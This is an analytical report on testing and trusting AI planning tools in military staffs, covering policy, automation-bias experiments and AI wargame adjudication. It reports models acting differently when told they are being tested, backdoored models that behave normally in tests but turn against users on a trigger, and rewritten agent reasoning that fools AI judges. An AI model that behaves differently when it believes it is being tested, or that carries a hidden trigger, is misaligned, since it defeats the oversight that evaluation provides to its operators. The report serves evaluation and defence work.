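A mission envelope states the role and conditions in which people may trust the tool. The idea comes partly from self-driving cars, whose developers declare the roads, weather and speeds that a car can handle. Staying inside the envelope is harder in war, because the enemy can push a brigade out of it by jamming a data feed or destroying a bridge. A useful envelope therefore needs an alarm that goes off when the brigade leaves it.

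Some claims concern how the tool reached an answer. A tool that guessed tonight's fuel stocks from last week's report may have come close by luck, and only a record of its steps would reveal the guess. AI judges can read thousands of such records, but people can manipulate their verdicts. Richard and colleagues cite research in which rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. They would use such judges to decide which records need a closer look, not to certify a system.

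Executable constraints are rules that a separate program enforces before an action takes effect. The brigade's fuel and bridge check is one, which is why the resupply claim is so well supported. The program gives the same result for a route even if the model's memory has changed, the second run differs from the first, or five subagents helped to write it. No similar program can determine whether an attack is wise.

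### Behaviour during tests

Relying on test results also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) examined this assumption with 20 language models. Each model played a national leader deciding whether to start a war and rated its willingness from 0 to 100. The forecasts varied five factors, each either low or high, giving 32 combinations: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Every model rated each combination ten times with the plain prompt and ten times after the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values".

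That sentence lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. The drop ranged from 5.4 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 26.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, whose average ended close to zero.

The added sentence also changed which facts most affected the models' scores. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models under the plain prompt, but civilian victims had the largest effect on 12 when the sentence was added. After adjusting for the narrower range of scores, Chupilkin found that success and domestic support lost influence, while the average change in the effect of civilian victims was too small to distinguish from zero.

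Chupilkin says that the results show that the models reacted to evaluation but don't establish deception. The added sentence names the standard for the test, so a model may have taken it as a hint about the answer the user wanted. The plain prompt, with its list of lows and highs, also looks more like a test than real staff work, so the experiment compared an announced test with an unannounced one. The models received no maps, orders or planning tools, so the scores don't show how a planning tool would behave in a headquarters.

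Even so, a test team can easily use the same method. It can give a planning tool the same 50 problems with and without the word "exercise" in the order, and vary one fact at a time, such as civilian traffic on the route. If the tool avoids crowded roads only when the order mentions an exercise, its test results overstate its caution. This matters less for the resupply claim, because the checking program applies the same limits whether or not the order mentions an exercise.

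A deliberately tampered model poses a harder problem. In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn of models that behave normally in tests but work against their users when a particular trigger appears. They cite research suggesting that such behaviour can survive standard safety measures. Testers who don't know the trigger will probably never activate it.

### What policy requires in late 2026

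The main American policy on military autonomy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the original version defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The 2023 revision sets requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It doesn't ban any particular weapon, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters (Breaking Defense, 2023).

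Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive leaves out software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action because such software doesn't itself attack anything. They think this omission rests on a mistaken belief that these tools leave human judgment intact, when the software has already shaped the choices the commander sees. They want the directive to require legal review, readable records of the software's reasoning, and a named person to answer for each engagement in which AI generated targets or recommended lethal force. The records would help investigators, but a model's explanations sometimes omit what influenced its output.

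CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* suggests treating software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That definition would exclude a resupply program, which could face a weapons review if the directive covered every planning aid. Someone might also object to the broader coverage because staff officers have always shaped a commander's choices, and nobody certifies them as weapons.

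The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. A staff that cites the directive should check which version is in force. The memorandum also gave defence and intelligence officials until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI. These methods had to be reviewed before any publication, so planners may have no standard method to follow even if the officials met the deadline.

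NSPM-11 requires testing of AI throughout the national security agencies, including tools that fall outside Directive 3000.09. It defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones. The resupply case supports a claim of reliability, but a brigade that expects to fight outside its envelope would also need evidence of robustness.

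Written requirements aren't always met. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers an October report by a congressional watchdog in which officials acknowledged that Pentagon AI projects don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines.

The Pentagon has a stricter rule for software. An instruction that took effect on 8 September treats AI-generated code as unverified and requires teams to record the models and versions they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction doesn't cover plans, but a staff could treat a machine's draft order the same way.

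CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that commanders set the times, places and purposes for which staffs may use a decision-support tool. It also recommends that units recertify regularly and share performance data with analysts, and that operators involved in lethal operations pass examinations. Each unit would appoint a "responsible AI officer" to document the tool's failures and the users' mistakes. In the resupply case, another unit's report of a bad bridge calculation would be a useful expiry condition, because the brigade could then suspend its own tool.

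### Outdated tools and staged fielding

Validation takes time, and delay has drawbacks. NSPM-11 argues that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI through "undue bureaucracy" while competitors fielded their own systems, and it calls for the most advanced models to reach national security staff "without delay". This concern is reasonable. If testing takes nine months and the vendor releases a better model every three months, the brigade will always be about three versions behind. Officers who plan by hand during the wait also make mistakes.

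Staged fielding addresses much of this objection. The brigade could first run the tool alongside its own planners without acting on the output, and then use it for daytime resupply on surveyed roads. It would add night moves and damaged routes once it had evidence that the tool could handle them. Suppose the staff writes ten resupply plans a week, and the tool saves three hours on each after checking. Waiting 26 weeks for full validation would forgo 780 hours of savings. If the tool were ready for six of the ten weekly plans after four weeks, the brigade would recover 396 of those hours, about half, while validation continued on the harder cases.

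The Pentagon has adopted part of this approach for weapons that shoot down drones. Executive Gov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo that Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, signed on 28 September. The memo tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and approvers to give interim or time-limited approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk. It doesn't apply to planning tools, and drones are an easier case because everyone can see when one gets through. Interim approval for a planning tool should therefore start with tasks whose errors people will notice quickly.

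Updates need a similar arrangement. American regulators let medical device makers agree in advance on a limited range of changes, and Richard and colleagues suggest adapting this to military AI. The brigade could specify that a new model version may replace the old one if it passes a fixed set of resupply problems and the checking program hasn't changed. Approving an update might then take an afternoon instead of nine months. The staff should replace some of the problems from time to time, or the vendor may end up tuning the tool to pass them.

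Each stage still needs its own argument. Even months of quiet daytime deliveries are weak evidence of how well the tool will plan night convoys under fire. A temporary approval may also become permanent because everyone has grown used to the tool. The expiry date helps only if the logistics officer is willing to switch the tool off on that date and still has planners who can do the work by hand.

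## How people misjudge machine advice

Even a well-tested tool can do harm if planners misjudge its advice. They may follow the advice when other available evidence shows that it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias, or reject it when it is better than the alternative, which is called algorithm aversion. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 that killed three people after the Patriot missile system's tracking and identification software failed. Normal practice favoured the system's automatic settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives an example of the opposite error, the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By that paper's account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly and the crew overruled it.

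Most experiments on military users test target identification. An aircraft is either hostile or it isn't, so researchers can count errors easily. Plans are harder to judge, and there is less evidence on them.

### Cadets and aircraft

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. They then usually received a recommendation and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random.

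The researchers measured automation bias in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice themselves. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8% of the time and the public 18%. The paper also gives lower figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, which are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right.

Cadets and members of the public reported nearly the same trust in AI, averaging 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a survey of their trust would not have revealed the difference in their behaviour.

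The cadets were also better at the task, identifying 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice. The public identified 52%, little better than guessing. Someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart has good reason to accept help, so some of the public's switching was probably sensible. But the gap in switching remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

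Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) credits the cadets' training, but nobody assigned that training at random. The cadets also differed from the public in having chosen a military career, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training made the difference. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

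The reported rates of algorithm aversion are much higher, at 44% for cadets and 45% for the public. The paper counts a round as aversion when the AI was right and the participant didn't switch answers. The totals suggest that this includes participants who already had the right answer and had no reason to switch. The cadets' rate is based on 516 rounds, close to the number of easier rounds in which they would have received any AI advice. The advice would have been right in about 258 of those rounds, and the paper counts 229 of them as rejections.

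Cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time in practice. At that rate, they would have made a mistake in only about 59 of the 258 real rounds, and they corrected about 29. By this rough estimate, they rejected good advice about half the time when they needed it, and perhaps more often, since the real rounds were harder than practice.

The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine didn't alert them. This is a serious gap for planning because the tested models' mission analyses failed mainly by leaving things out.

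The members of the public came from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier experiment, which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little background were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that people who know a little feel they understand AI before they have learned where it fails.

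If so, an officer who has just taken a half-day course might need more supervision than one who has never used the tool. But the survey compared different people and didn't follow anyone as they learned. The upper end of the curve is also weak evidence about expertise. Only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly, so a strong background mostly meant having used AI or heard a lot about it.

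### Military users who held back

*Black Box Warfare*, a study published in July 2026, found that people with military experience were averse to machine advice. Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, and two colleagues built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve strikes recommended by human intelligence officers than by the software, especially when many civilians might be harmed. He found no evidence of automation bias.

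Participants treated the two sources differently, but the difference doesn't show which response was right. If they had no record of the software's accuracy, some caution was reasonable.

When stakes are high, a small difference in trust could also produce a large difference in behaviour. Suppose an officer thinks a human's recommendation is 85% likely to be sound and a machine's is 80% likely. For a strike that threatens little harm to civilians, the officer might require only 60% and approve both. For one that threatens heavy civilian harm, the officer might require 82% and approve only the human's. The officer's trust in the machine is the same in both cases, but an observer would see aversion to it only in the dangerous one.

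These results seem to conflict with reports from Gaza. A reader of Schneier's (2026) *AI for Military Support*, a blog post about the study, quoted a passage from it about Israeli operators who reportedly approved some of a system's targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. Either way, an experiment on individual judgment can't show what happens when a headquarters sets a quota or tells its officers to trust the software.

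In an Australian experiment, machine advice had no statistically significant effect on trainee officers' decisions, whether or not the advice was correct. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed each of 81 trainees twelve video clips of about 20 seconds. The trainees controlled a simulated gun and were to shoot only if the person on screen showed hostile intent. The advice came as labels on some clips, like those from object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

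Trainees made many mistakes that good labels could have prevented. The published estimates imply that, in the sharper footage of one series, they decided correctly about 93% of the time when the person held a rifle but only about 29% when the person held a camera. The researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels altogether. With 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

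### Why both errors can occur in one headquarters

The Australian trainees could see the person for themselves, but a logistics officer reading a machine's estimate of the enemy's reserve has nothing comparable to look at and may rely on the machine more. The same officer might dismiss a correct fuel calculation because it contradicts twenty years of experience, so automation bias and aversion can coexist within one staff and even one person.

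General warnings about AI mistakes can increase a staff's total errors. Suppose a staff's own option differs from the machine's in 100 cases, and the machine's is better in 70 of them. The staff switches to the machine's option in 40 of those 70 cases and in 10 of the other 30, so it makes 30 errors of aversion and 10 of automation bias. If a lecture on AI mistakes then makes the staff switch half as often in both kinds of case, errors of automation bias fall to 5 but errors of aversion rise to 50, and total errors rise from 40 to 55.

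In this example, the lecture would still be worthwhile if wrongly adopting a plan does more than four times as much harm as wrongly rejecting one. A commander who measured only automation bias would call the lecture a success either way.

### When the machine's plan comes first

Planners who read a machine's draft before thinking about the problem may judge every later option against it. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested this with a task much closer to planning than aircraft recognition. They asked 30 airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to reroute flights around bad weather. Each pilot used one of three versions of a planning aid:

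- The first let pilots sketch routes on a map, and the computer worked out fuel and arrival times.
- The second also let them set limits, such as light turbulence at most, and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- The third also suggested a route automatically as soon as it detected a problem.

In the third of the four cases, the computer suggested a poor route because it treated the weather forecast as certain. The researchers wanted to know whether pilots who saw this suggestion at the start would forget what they knew about forecasts.

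Which version of the aid pilots used strongly affected how they reasoned and how well they performed. Researchers on automation bias often cite the experiment as evidence that a computer's early suggestion can lead skilled users towards a poorer plan. Layton and colleagues found no apparent link between pilots' flying hours and their performance, although 30 pilots are too few to rule one out.

The pilots' spoken comments on an easier case suggest how this can happen. One pilot, sketching his own southern route, said the storm might move farther south than forecast and adjusted the route to allow for it. A pilot with the second version decided to go north, asked the computer for a route and said it looked like what he had in mind. Both choices were reasonable, but the first pilot had to consider how the storm might move to sketch his route, whereas the second could approve the computer's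 route without doing so.

An early suggestion can also help. In another case, the researchers expected pilots who sketched their own routes to overlook headwinds to the south, which the computer included in its calculations. So an early suggestion is most useful when the computer's model includes something people tend to miss, and most dangerous when the model leaves out something people know.

Seeing a machine's plan first can bias a brigade staff's own alternative as well as its judgment of the machine's plan. If the machine proposes a valley route to a bridge, for example, the staff may then write another version of that route with the same weak flank. The two plans will look about equally good, and the officers may take their similarity as evidence that the machine's plan is sound. They can avoid this by drafting their own plan before they see the machine's, though this takes some time.

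### An assistant that took up attention

Advice can also do harm when people neither follow nor reject it. In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) studied a prototype assistant from CAE, a company that makes military simulators. Ten CAE employees with no military experience defended a simulated site and dealt with intruders, attacks and false alarms. They commanded a drone, a patrol boat, a guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle.

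The assistant used three language models. One wrote a plan for the whole scenario, another suggested the next step whenever the situation changed, and the third answered questions. Each participant worked with and without the assistant, at a slow pace with five threats and at a fast pace with fourteen.

At the fast pace, participants investigated 84% of threats without the assistant but only 67% with it, a drop from about twelve threats to nine. They fully resolved about six either way. Eye-tracking suggests the assistant didn't help because reading its text took time away from watching the simulation. Participants spent about a fifth of their time looking at the text, and about a quarter less time watching the simulation than they did without the assistant.

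The assistant's first model received the list of coming threats at the start, an advantage no real assistant would have. But the assistant lacked the units' positions, so it couldn't tell which one was closest. Most of its suggestions seemed credible to the researchers, but it invented a main entrance on the side of the site that faced water. When a participant asked for another armed unit, it replied that more were available, although there was only one.

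This was a small test of novices with 2024 models and a crude text display, and the task may have been too simple to need help. Experienced officers with a better display might well gain from a similar assistant. The experiment also tested immediate responses, whereas a staff with six hours to plan can read a page of text without losing track of a threat. But CAE reported an unflattering result for its own prototype, which makes the result more believable than the usual vendor claim.

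A planning staff should account for the time it spends reading a tool's options, because it could use that time for other work, such as studying the ground. If a tool produces ten options and an officer needs 15 minutes to read each one properly, the reading takes two and a half hours before the staff has checked anything.

### How well people judge whole plans

Experiments in which officers judge complete machine-generated plans against a known standard are hard to find. In the closest published test, *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 30 civilians online to judge plans for puzzles in which a robot moves balls between rooms. A plan was correct if it followed the rules and put every ball in the right room, whereas plans for a river crossing have no such definitive test.

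Participants judged two plans from each of four planners and earned a bonus for accuracy. One planner, a conventional search program, was always right. Participants judged 88% of its plans correctly and wrongly rejected the rest. Another, a language model, was right half the time, and participants judged 76% of its plans correctly. The difference between these two rates could be due to chance.

When the language model's plans came with explanations, participants' accuracy rose to 88%. But the explanations also included whether each plan was right, for example that it was wrong because the robot never moved ball 4. Participants saw this before deciding and still made mistakes in about one case in eight, so people don't always use a correct verdict when they have one. The test doesn't show that a model's own reasons, which may be wrong, would help people judge its plans.

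The fourth planner let people choose a step from which the model would rewrite the plan. Their trust rose slightly and their accuracy fell to 69%, though neither change was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed the revised plan was better, even though the same model wrote it. A staff could make the same mistake after asking a chatbot to fix the weak flank in its plan, since the new version may respond to the complaint and still leave the flank open.

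*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), an experiment on AI assistants for everyday tasks, counts trust as calibrated if a user trusts a plan that experts rate 5 out of 5, or distrusts one with any lower rating. That standard is strict for military drafts. A plan rated 4 covers the whole task, but some details are missing or wrong. A brigade should usually repair such a plan, and neither trust nor distrust describes that decision well.

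### Why a more reliable tool's errors are harder to catch

People may catch a smaller share of a tool's errors as the tool improves, apparently because occasional errors keep them alert. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

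A better tool can still be worth having. Suppose a reviewer's attention changes with the tool's quality as follows, in a made-up example.

| Unsound options per 100 | Share the reviewer catches | Unsound options that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% | 6 |
| 10 | 30% | 7 |
| 2 | 10% | 1.8 |

Cutting the number of unsound options from 20 to 10 makes the outcome slightly worse, because the reviewer's attention drops faster than the tool improves. The most accurate tool is still the safest overall, even though the reviewer misses nine out of ten of its errors. To judge an upgrade, a staff therefore has to multiply the tool's error rate by the share of errors that reviewers miss.

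Warning signs are also harder to act on when unsound options are rare. Suppose a march time that looks too short appears in 70% of unsound options and 10% of sound ones. If 20% of all options are unsound, an option with such a march time has a 64% chance of being unsound. If only 2% are unsound, the chance falls to about 13%, and an officer who called the option unsound on that basis would be wrong about seven times out of eight.

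Less checking can be the right decision when few options are unsound. With the bridge payoffs, rejecting an unsound option instead of executing it saves 4 points. A careful review that catches 70% of unsound options is worth 0.56 points per option when 20% are unsound, but only 0.06 when 2% are. If the review takes staff time worth 0.1 points, it is worthwhile only at the 20% rate.

But this calculation assumes that errors are spread evenly. If the two unsound options in a hundred are both among ten river crossings, 20% of the crossings are unsound, and every crossing is worth a careful review. The staff can then spend less time reviewing the road marches. An officer who relaxes because the tool has been right for months is likely to check the crossings less too.

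### Explanations, labels and agreement

Many designers hope that explanations will help people judge how much to rely on machine advice. In the Israeli study, more detailed information about each target removed the difference between participants' willingness to follow the software and their willingness to follow human officers. Explanations also made participants' evaluations of the software more thoughtful, according to the abstract. Removing the difference is an improvement only if the software deserved as much trust as the officers, which the published summaries don't establish.

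Explanations may make people more accurate without making them like the tool. A National Intelligence University study (2023) found that experienced professionals were more accurate when an AI agent's recommendations were easier to explain. Yet people who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms. Those who didn't consider themselves experts accepted more recommendations when the agent presented them differently each time, which suggests that presentation alone can affect acceptance.

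Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI, if they are too simple or demand too much thought. The section on humanitarian law in DeepSeek-V3.2's hospital plan could have misled a reader in this way.

Descriptions of the adviser's testing strongly affected cadets in the West Point study. According to the paper's text, cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The public's rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. The paper's summary statistics give overall rates about twice as high, so the contrast is more dependable than the exact figures.

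Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration. The response was reasonable given what the cadets had read, but the researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random, so the label was unrelated to accuracy in this experiment. The result shows that cadets respond to claims about testing, presumably including false ones. A vendor could therefore get them to rely on its plans by labeling every option "extensively tested", without improving any of the plans.

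A label on the whole tool also can't help a planner choose between its options. A confidence score for each option could help, but only if someone has checked that the scores are calibrated.

People also trust an AI more when it agrees with them. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, a pilot study for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) asked 263 untrained civilians to decide which casualties to treat first and then to rate an AI's decisions. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the AI had made the same choice as the participant. Explanations had the most effect when the two already agreed, so Smith and colleagues conclude that explanations reinforce trust more than they create it. The separate effect of having no explanation was too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

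It can be rational for a staff to trust a tool more when it agrees with them. Suppose the staff and the tool each have to choose between the road and the valley, the staff is right 70% of the time and the tool 80%, and their errors are independent. They will agree in 62 cases out of 100 and be right in 56 of those, or 90%. If the tool has learned to copy the staff's preferences, its agreement adds no evidence, and the staff is still right only 70% of the time.

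Any project that tailors AI to individual decision-makers risks depriving them of a second opinion. The DARPA programme behind the pilot is investigating whether people delegate more readily to an AI that decides as they would. They may well do so, but a commander who favours bold attacks would then receive bold plans and trust them because they look right.

### When people and machines do worse together

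A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with a machine did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, though they could still do better than people without help. Planners often assume that an officer with a good tool will do better than either would alone.

The staff and tool from the last example show how this can happen. In the 62 cases where they agree, it makes no difference which one the staff follows. In the other 38, the tool is right 24 times and the staff 14. A staff that always followed the tool would be right in 80 cases. If it settled each disagreement by tossing a coin, it would be right in 75, more than the 70 it would get right alone but fewer than the tool's 80. To beat the tool, the staff has to pick the right side in more than 24 of the 38 disagreements (63%). If it picked correctly every time,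 it would be right in 94 cases.

The gain from combining people and AI depends on people knowing when to override the machine, and often they don't. The workers in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, for example, overrode the stronger AI too often. Vaccaro and colleagues found losses where the AI was better than people alone, but gains where people were better. One plausible reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at spotting the machine's mistakes.

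They also found losses in decision-making tasks and better results in tasks that involved creating something. Few of the experiments resembled military planning, which includes both kinds of task. A staff might therefore gain from using a tool to draft the movement table and the first version of the order, but lose from using it to recommend an option to the commander.

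## Wargaming a generated option

Staffs wargame each option to learn how it would fare once the enemy responded. They cannot learn this by checking the draft's fuel figures, legal limits and missing sections. In a typical turn, the friendly side takes an action, the enemy player picks a damaging reaction, and the friendly side answers with a counteraction. Someone then rules on the result, and the next turn starts from there.

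### One crossing, move by move

Suppose a language model has drafted a plan for a brigade that must seize a bridge by dawn. At 02:00 an infantry battalion starts crossing the river in twelve boats at a bend 4 kilometres upstream. The plan allots an hour for the crossing. The infantry then walks to the far end of the bridge and captures it, and the tanks drive across. In the wargame, the brigade's intelligence officer plays the enemy, whose reserve is in camp 30 kilometres from the bridge.

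| Turn | Action | Reaction | Counteraction | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The infantry starts crossing | An observation post hears the engines, calls in mortars and alerts the reserve | The brigade's battery fires on the mortars | The brigade loses two boats, and the crossing takes 90 minutes |
| 2 | The infantry walks to the bridge | The reserve leaves camp at 02:30 | None, because the draft never says when the battery should switch from the mortars to the road | The reserve arrives at 04:30 and the infantry at 04:50 |
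| 3 | The infantry attacks | The reserve holds the bridge while engineers blow it up | None in the draft | The tanks stay on the near bank |

The infantry covers 3 kilometres an hour in the dark, so its walk takes 80 minutes. The reserve drives at 15 kilometres an hour and needs two hours. On the draft's timetable, the infantry would have reached the bridge at 04:20, ten minutes before the reserve. The half-hour delay at the river meant the infantry arrived twenty minutes after the reserve.

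While the others play, one officer records what the game reveals:

- Losses: two boats and about 20 soldiers, before the fight for the bridge begins.
- Broken assumptions: the crossing takes an hour, and the reserve stays in camp until dawn.
- Decision point: when the last boat lands, the commander must decide whether the battery switches to the road.
- Branch: if the enemy destroys the bridge, the engineers build a floating one at the bend.

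Because of the branch, the bridging trucks have to move from the back of the column to the front before it sets off for the river. The staff could not have learned this from a score of "lost".

### What a lost game establishes

The game shows one way the crossing could fail. A single game is enough to show this if the enemy could really make those moves and the rulings were reasonable. The staff can check both, for example by finding out whether the observation post has a radio and how fast trucks can drive on the reserve's road.

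A wargame can't supply the plan's probability of success, because that depends on what the enemy will choose to do:

chance of success = sum, over all enemy responses, of (chance of the response × chance that the plan beats it)

Repeated games can at best help estimate how often a plan beats each enemy response, not how likely the enemy is to choose that response. Suppose the plan beats a passive defence 90% of the time, a quick march by the reserve 50% of the time, and early demolition of the bridge 20% of the time. If the staff plays each response equally often, the plan wins 53% of its games, but its real chance of success depends on how likely each response is. If the enemy is 80% likely to stay passive and 10% likely to do each of the others, the chance of success is 79%. If the enemy is instead 80% likely to blow up the bridge and 10% likely to do each of the others, it is 30%.

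The staff can get a more useful number by finding the point at which the plan fails. If the crossing takes an hour, the infantry arrives first only if the reserve leaves camp after 02:20. If the crossing takes 90 minutes, that cutoff moves to 02:50. Intelligence officers may know how quickly the reserve has turned out before, and can say whether it will probably leave before or after the cutoff.

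A plan's win rate also depends on how thoroughly the opponent searches for a response. In *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026) kept one friendly plan fixed in each of 50 synthetic scenarios. The friendly plans won 46 games when the enemy side drew a single response at random, but 41 when it drew eight and kept the best. Three of the four researchers work for a company, Anote AI. The researchers caution that their scores may reward plans that experts would reject.

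The benchmark also appears to rate each side's plan separately for effectiveness, cost and risk, so an enemy plan's score doesn't rise if it hits a weak flank. A good enemy player looks for the response that does the most damage to the plan being tested, even if that response would work poorly against other plans.

The same experiment gives a reason to replay a plan after repairing it. In a second version, software agents proposed friendly plans and revised the best two to answer the enemy's strongest response. A revised plan scored best in 76% of scenarios, but the friendly side still won only 41 games. The reduction in enemy pressure was too small to distinguish from zero.

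### Who rules on each move

Somebody has to decide how long the mortars delay the boats, which wargamers call adjudication. Prussian officers in the 1820s settled such questions with tables and dice. By the 1870s, many umpires were using their own judgment instead because the rules were too slow. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) takes the names of three adjudication methods from a US Naval War College handbook and adds a fourth, the panel.

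In a replay of the crossing, the commander switches the battery to the road once the last boat has landed. The umpire must rule on how long the shelling delays the reserve.

| Method | How it works | Ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | A table gives the delay for one battery firing on a column | 15 minutes | The reserve arrives first |
| Semi-rigid | The umpire starts from the table, adds time because the road runs through a gorge, and writes down why | 25 minutes | The infantry arrives first |
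| Free | An experienced artillery officer decides | 40 minutes | The infantry arrives first |
| Panel | Four officers write down 10, 20, 30 and 60 minutes without conferring, and the median counts | 25 minutes | The infantry arrives first |

The plan and the enemy are the same in every row, but the commander would hear that the crossing fails in one case and works in the others. Stephen Downes-Martin, a wargaming specialist whose 2013 article Epstein draws on, therefore calls the adjudicator the dominant player and wants analysts to study adjudicators as they study the other players. He also argues that the players' reasoning is worth more than their decisions, so the umpire's note about the gorge belongs in the record.

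### How often an AI judge disagrees with itself

Language models now act as umpires too. Epstein's study, a single-author preprint from October 2026 that has not been peer reviewed, tested how much the method affects their rulings. It used 378 player actions from nine games of an exercise about the investigation that followed AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. For each action, a player stated the odds of success, the adjudicator converted those odds into a target number, and a 20-sided die decided the result.

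Epstein kept the actions and the die rolls and changed only the adjudicator. In one case, a player claimed a 60% chance and rolled a 10. The rulebook set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action passed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging freely, set the target at 12 and added nothing, so the same action failed.

To measure noise, Epstein had each judge rule on the same actions again about six weeks later. These are the shares of outcomes that changed:

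| Judge | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Both judges were more consistent when they started from the rulebook's number. The difference between the two judges was about 3 percentage points larger than the difference between repeat runs of the same judge, and nine games are too few to confirm even that gap. On this evidence, a headquarters that wants repeatable rulings should settle on a judging method before choosing a model.

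The noise matters most when two options score about the same. Suppose the crossing wins seven of its ten rulings and the road plan wins six. If each ruling has an independent 15% chance of changing when the game is re-run, the crossing's lead disappears or reverses in 44% of re-runs. Even at 4%, which is within the semi-rigid range, this happens 27% of the time. A one-point lead is therefore a poor reason to choose the crossing.

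Totals can hide these changes. A panel of four AI judges from different developers changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes. It turned 24 failures into passes and 16 passes into failures, so the number of passes rose by only 8, from 271 to 279. The brigade needs to know which of its own moves failed, and the totals don't show that.

The panel also gave little warning when a ruling departed from the rulebook. Such departures were about as common when the judges agreed as when they were far apart. Each judge could answer "not sure", but none did in any of the 1,511 rulings.

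Epstein also counted how many rulings supported each of the exercise's published conclusions. One conclusion rested on 190 rulings and held up in every judge's first run. Another rested on 15 and changed under four of the six alternative adjudicators and whenever a judge ruled a second time. The crossing depends on a single ruling about the length of the delay on the road. The staff would probably learn more from an hour spent timing that road and questioning an artillery officer than from another twenty games.

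The study measures how stable the rulings were, not whether they were correct. No human umpires ruled on the same actions, and the exercise had no answer key. The players estimated their own chances at 58.5% on average, while the estimates from the rulebook and all the AI judges were between 67% and 77%. The judges may have been right or too lenient, and re-running them wouldn't show which. A table with the wrong delay for artillery fire would give the brigade the same wrong answer every time.

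The players also followed a script, so nobody reacted to a ruling, and Epstein says the exercise isn't a wargame in the professional sense. Epstein founded a consultancy that could profit from wider use of these methods, as the preprint discloses. Another team would need to repeat the test on a military game with human umpires before a staff relied on the exact percentages.

### Language models as the enemy

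A staff short of officers may ask a model to play the enemy as well. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) showed that models could play games in which players describe their own moves instead of picking from a list. In the same year, Rivera and colleagues put off-the-shelf models in charge of simulated nations, scored how far they escalated, and found that several tended to escalate. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) calls that design the closest precedent to its own.

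Lamparth and colleagues, also in 2024, compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to the scenario's wording. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

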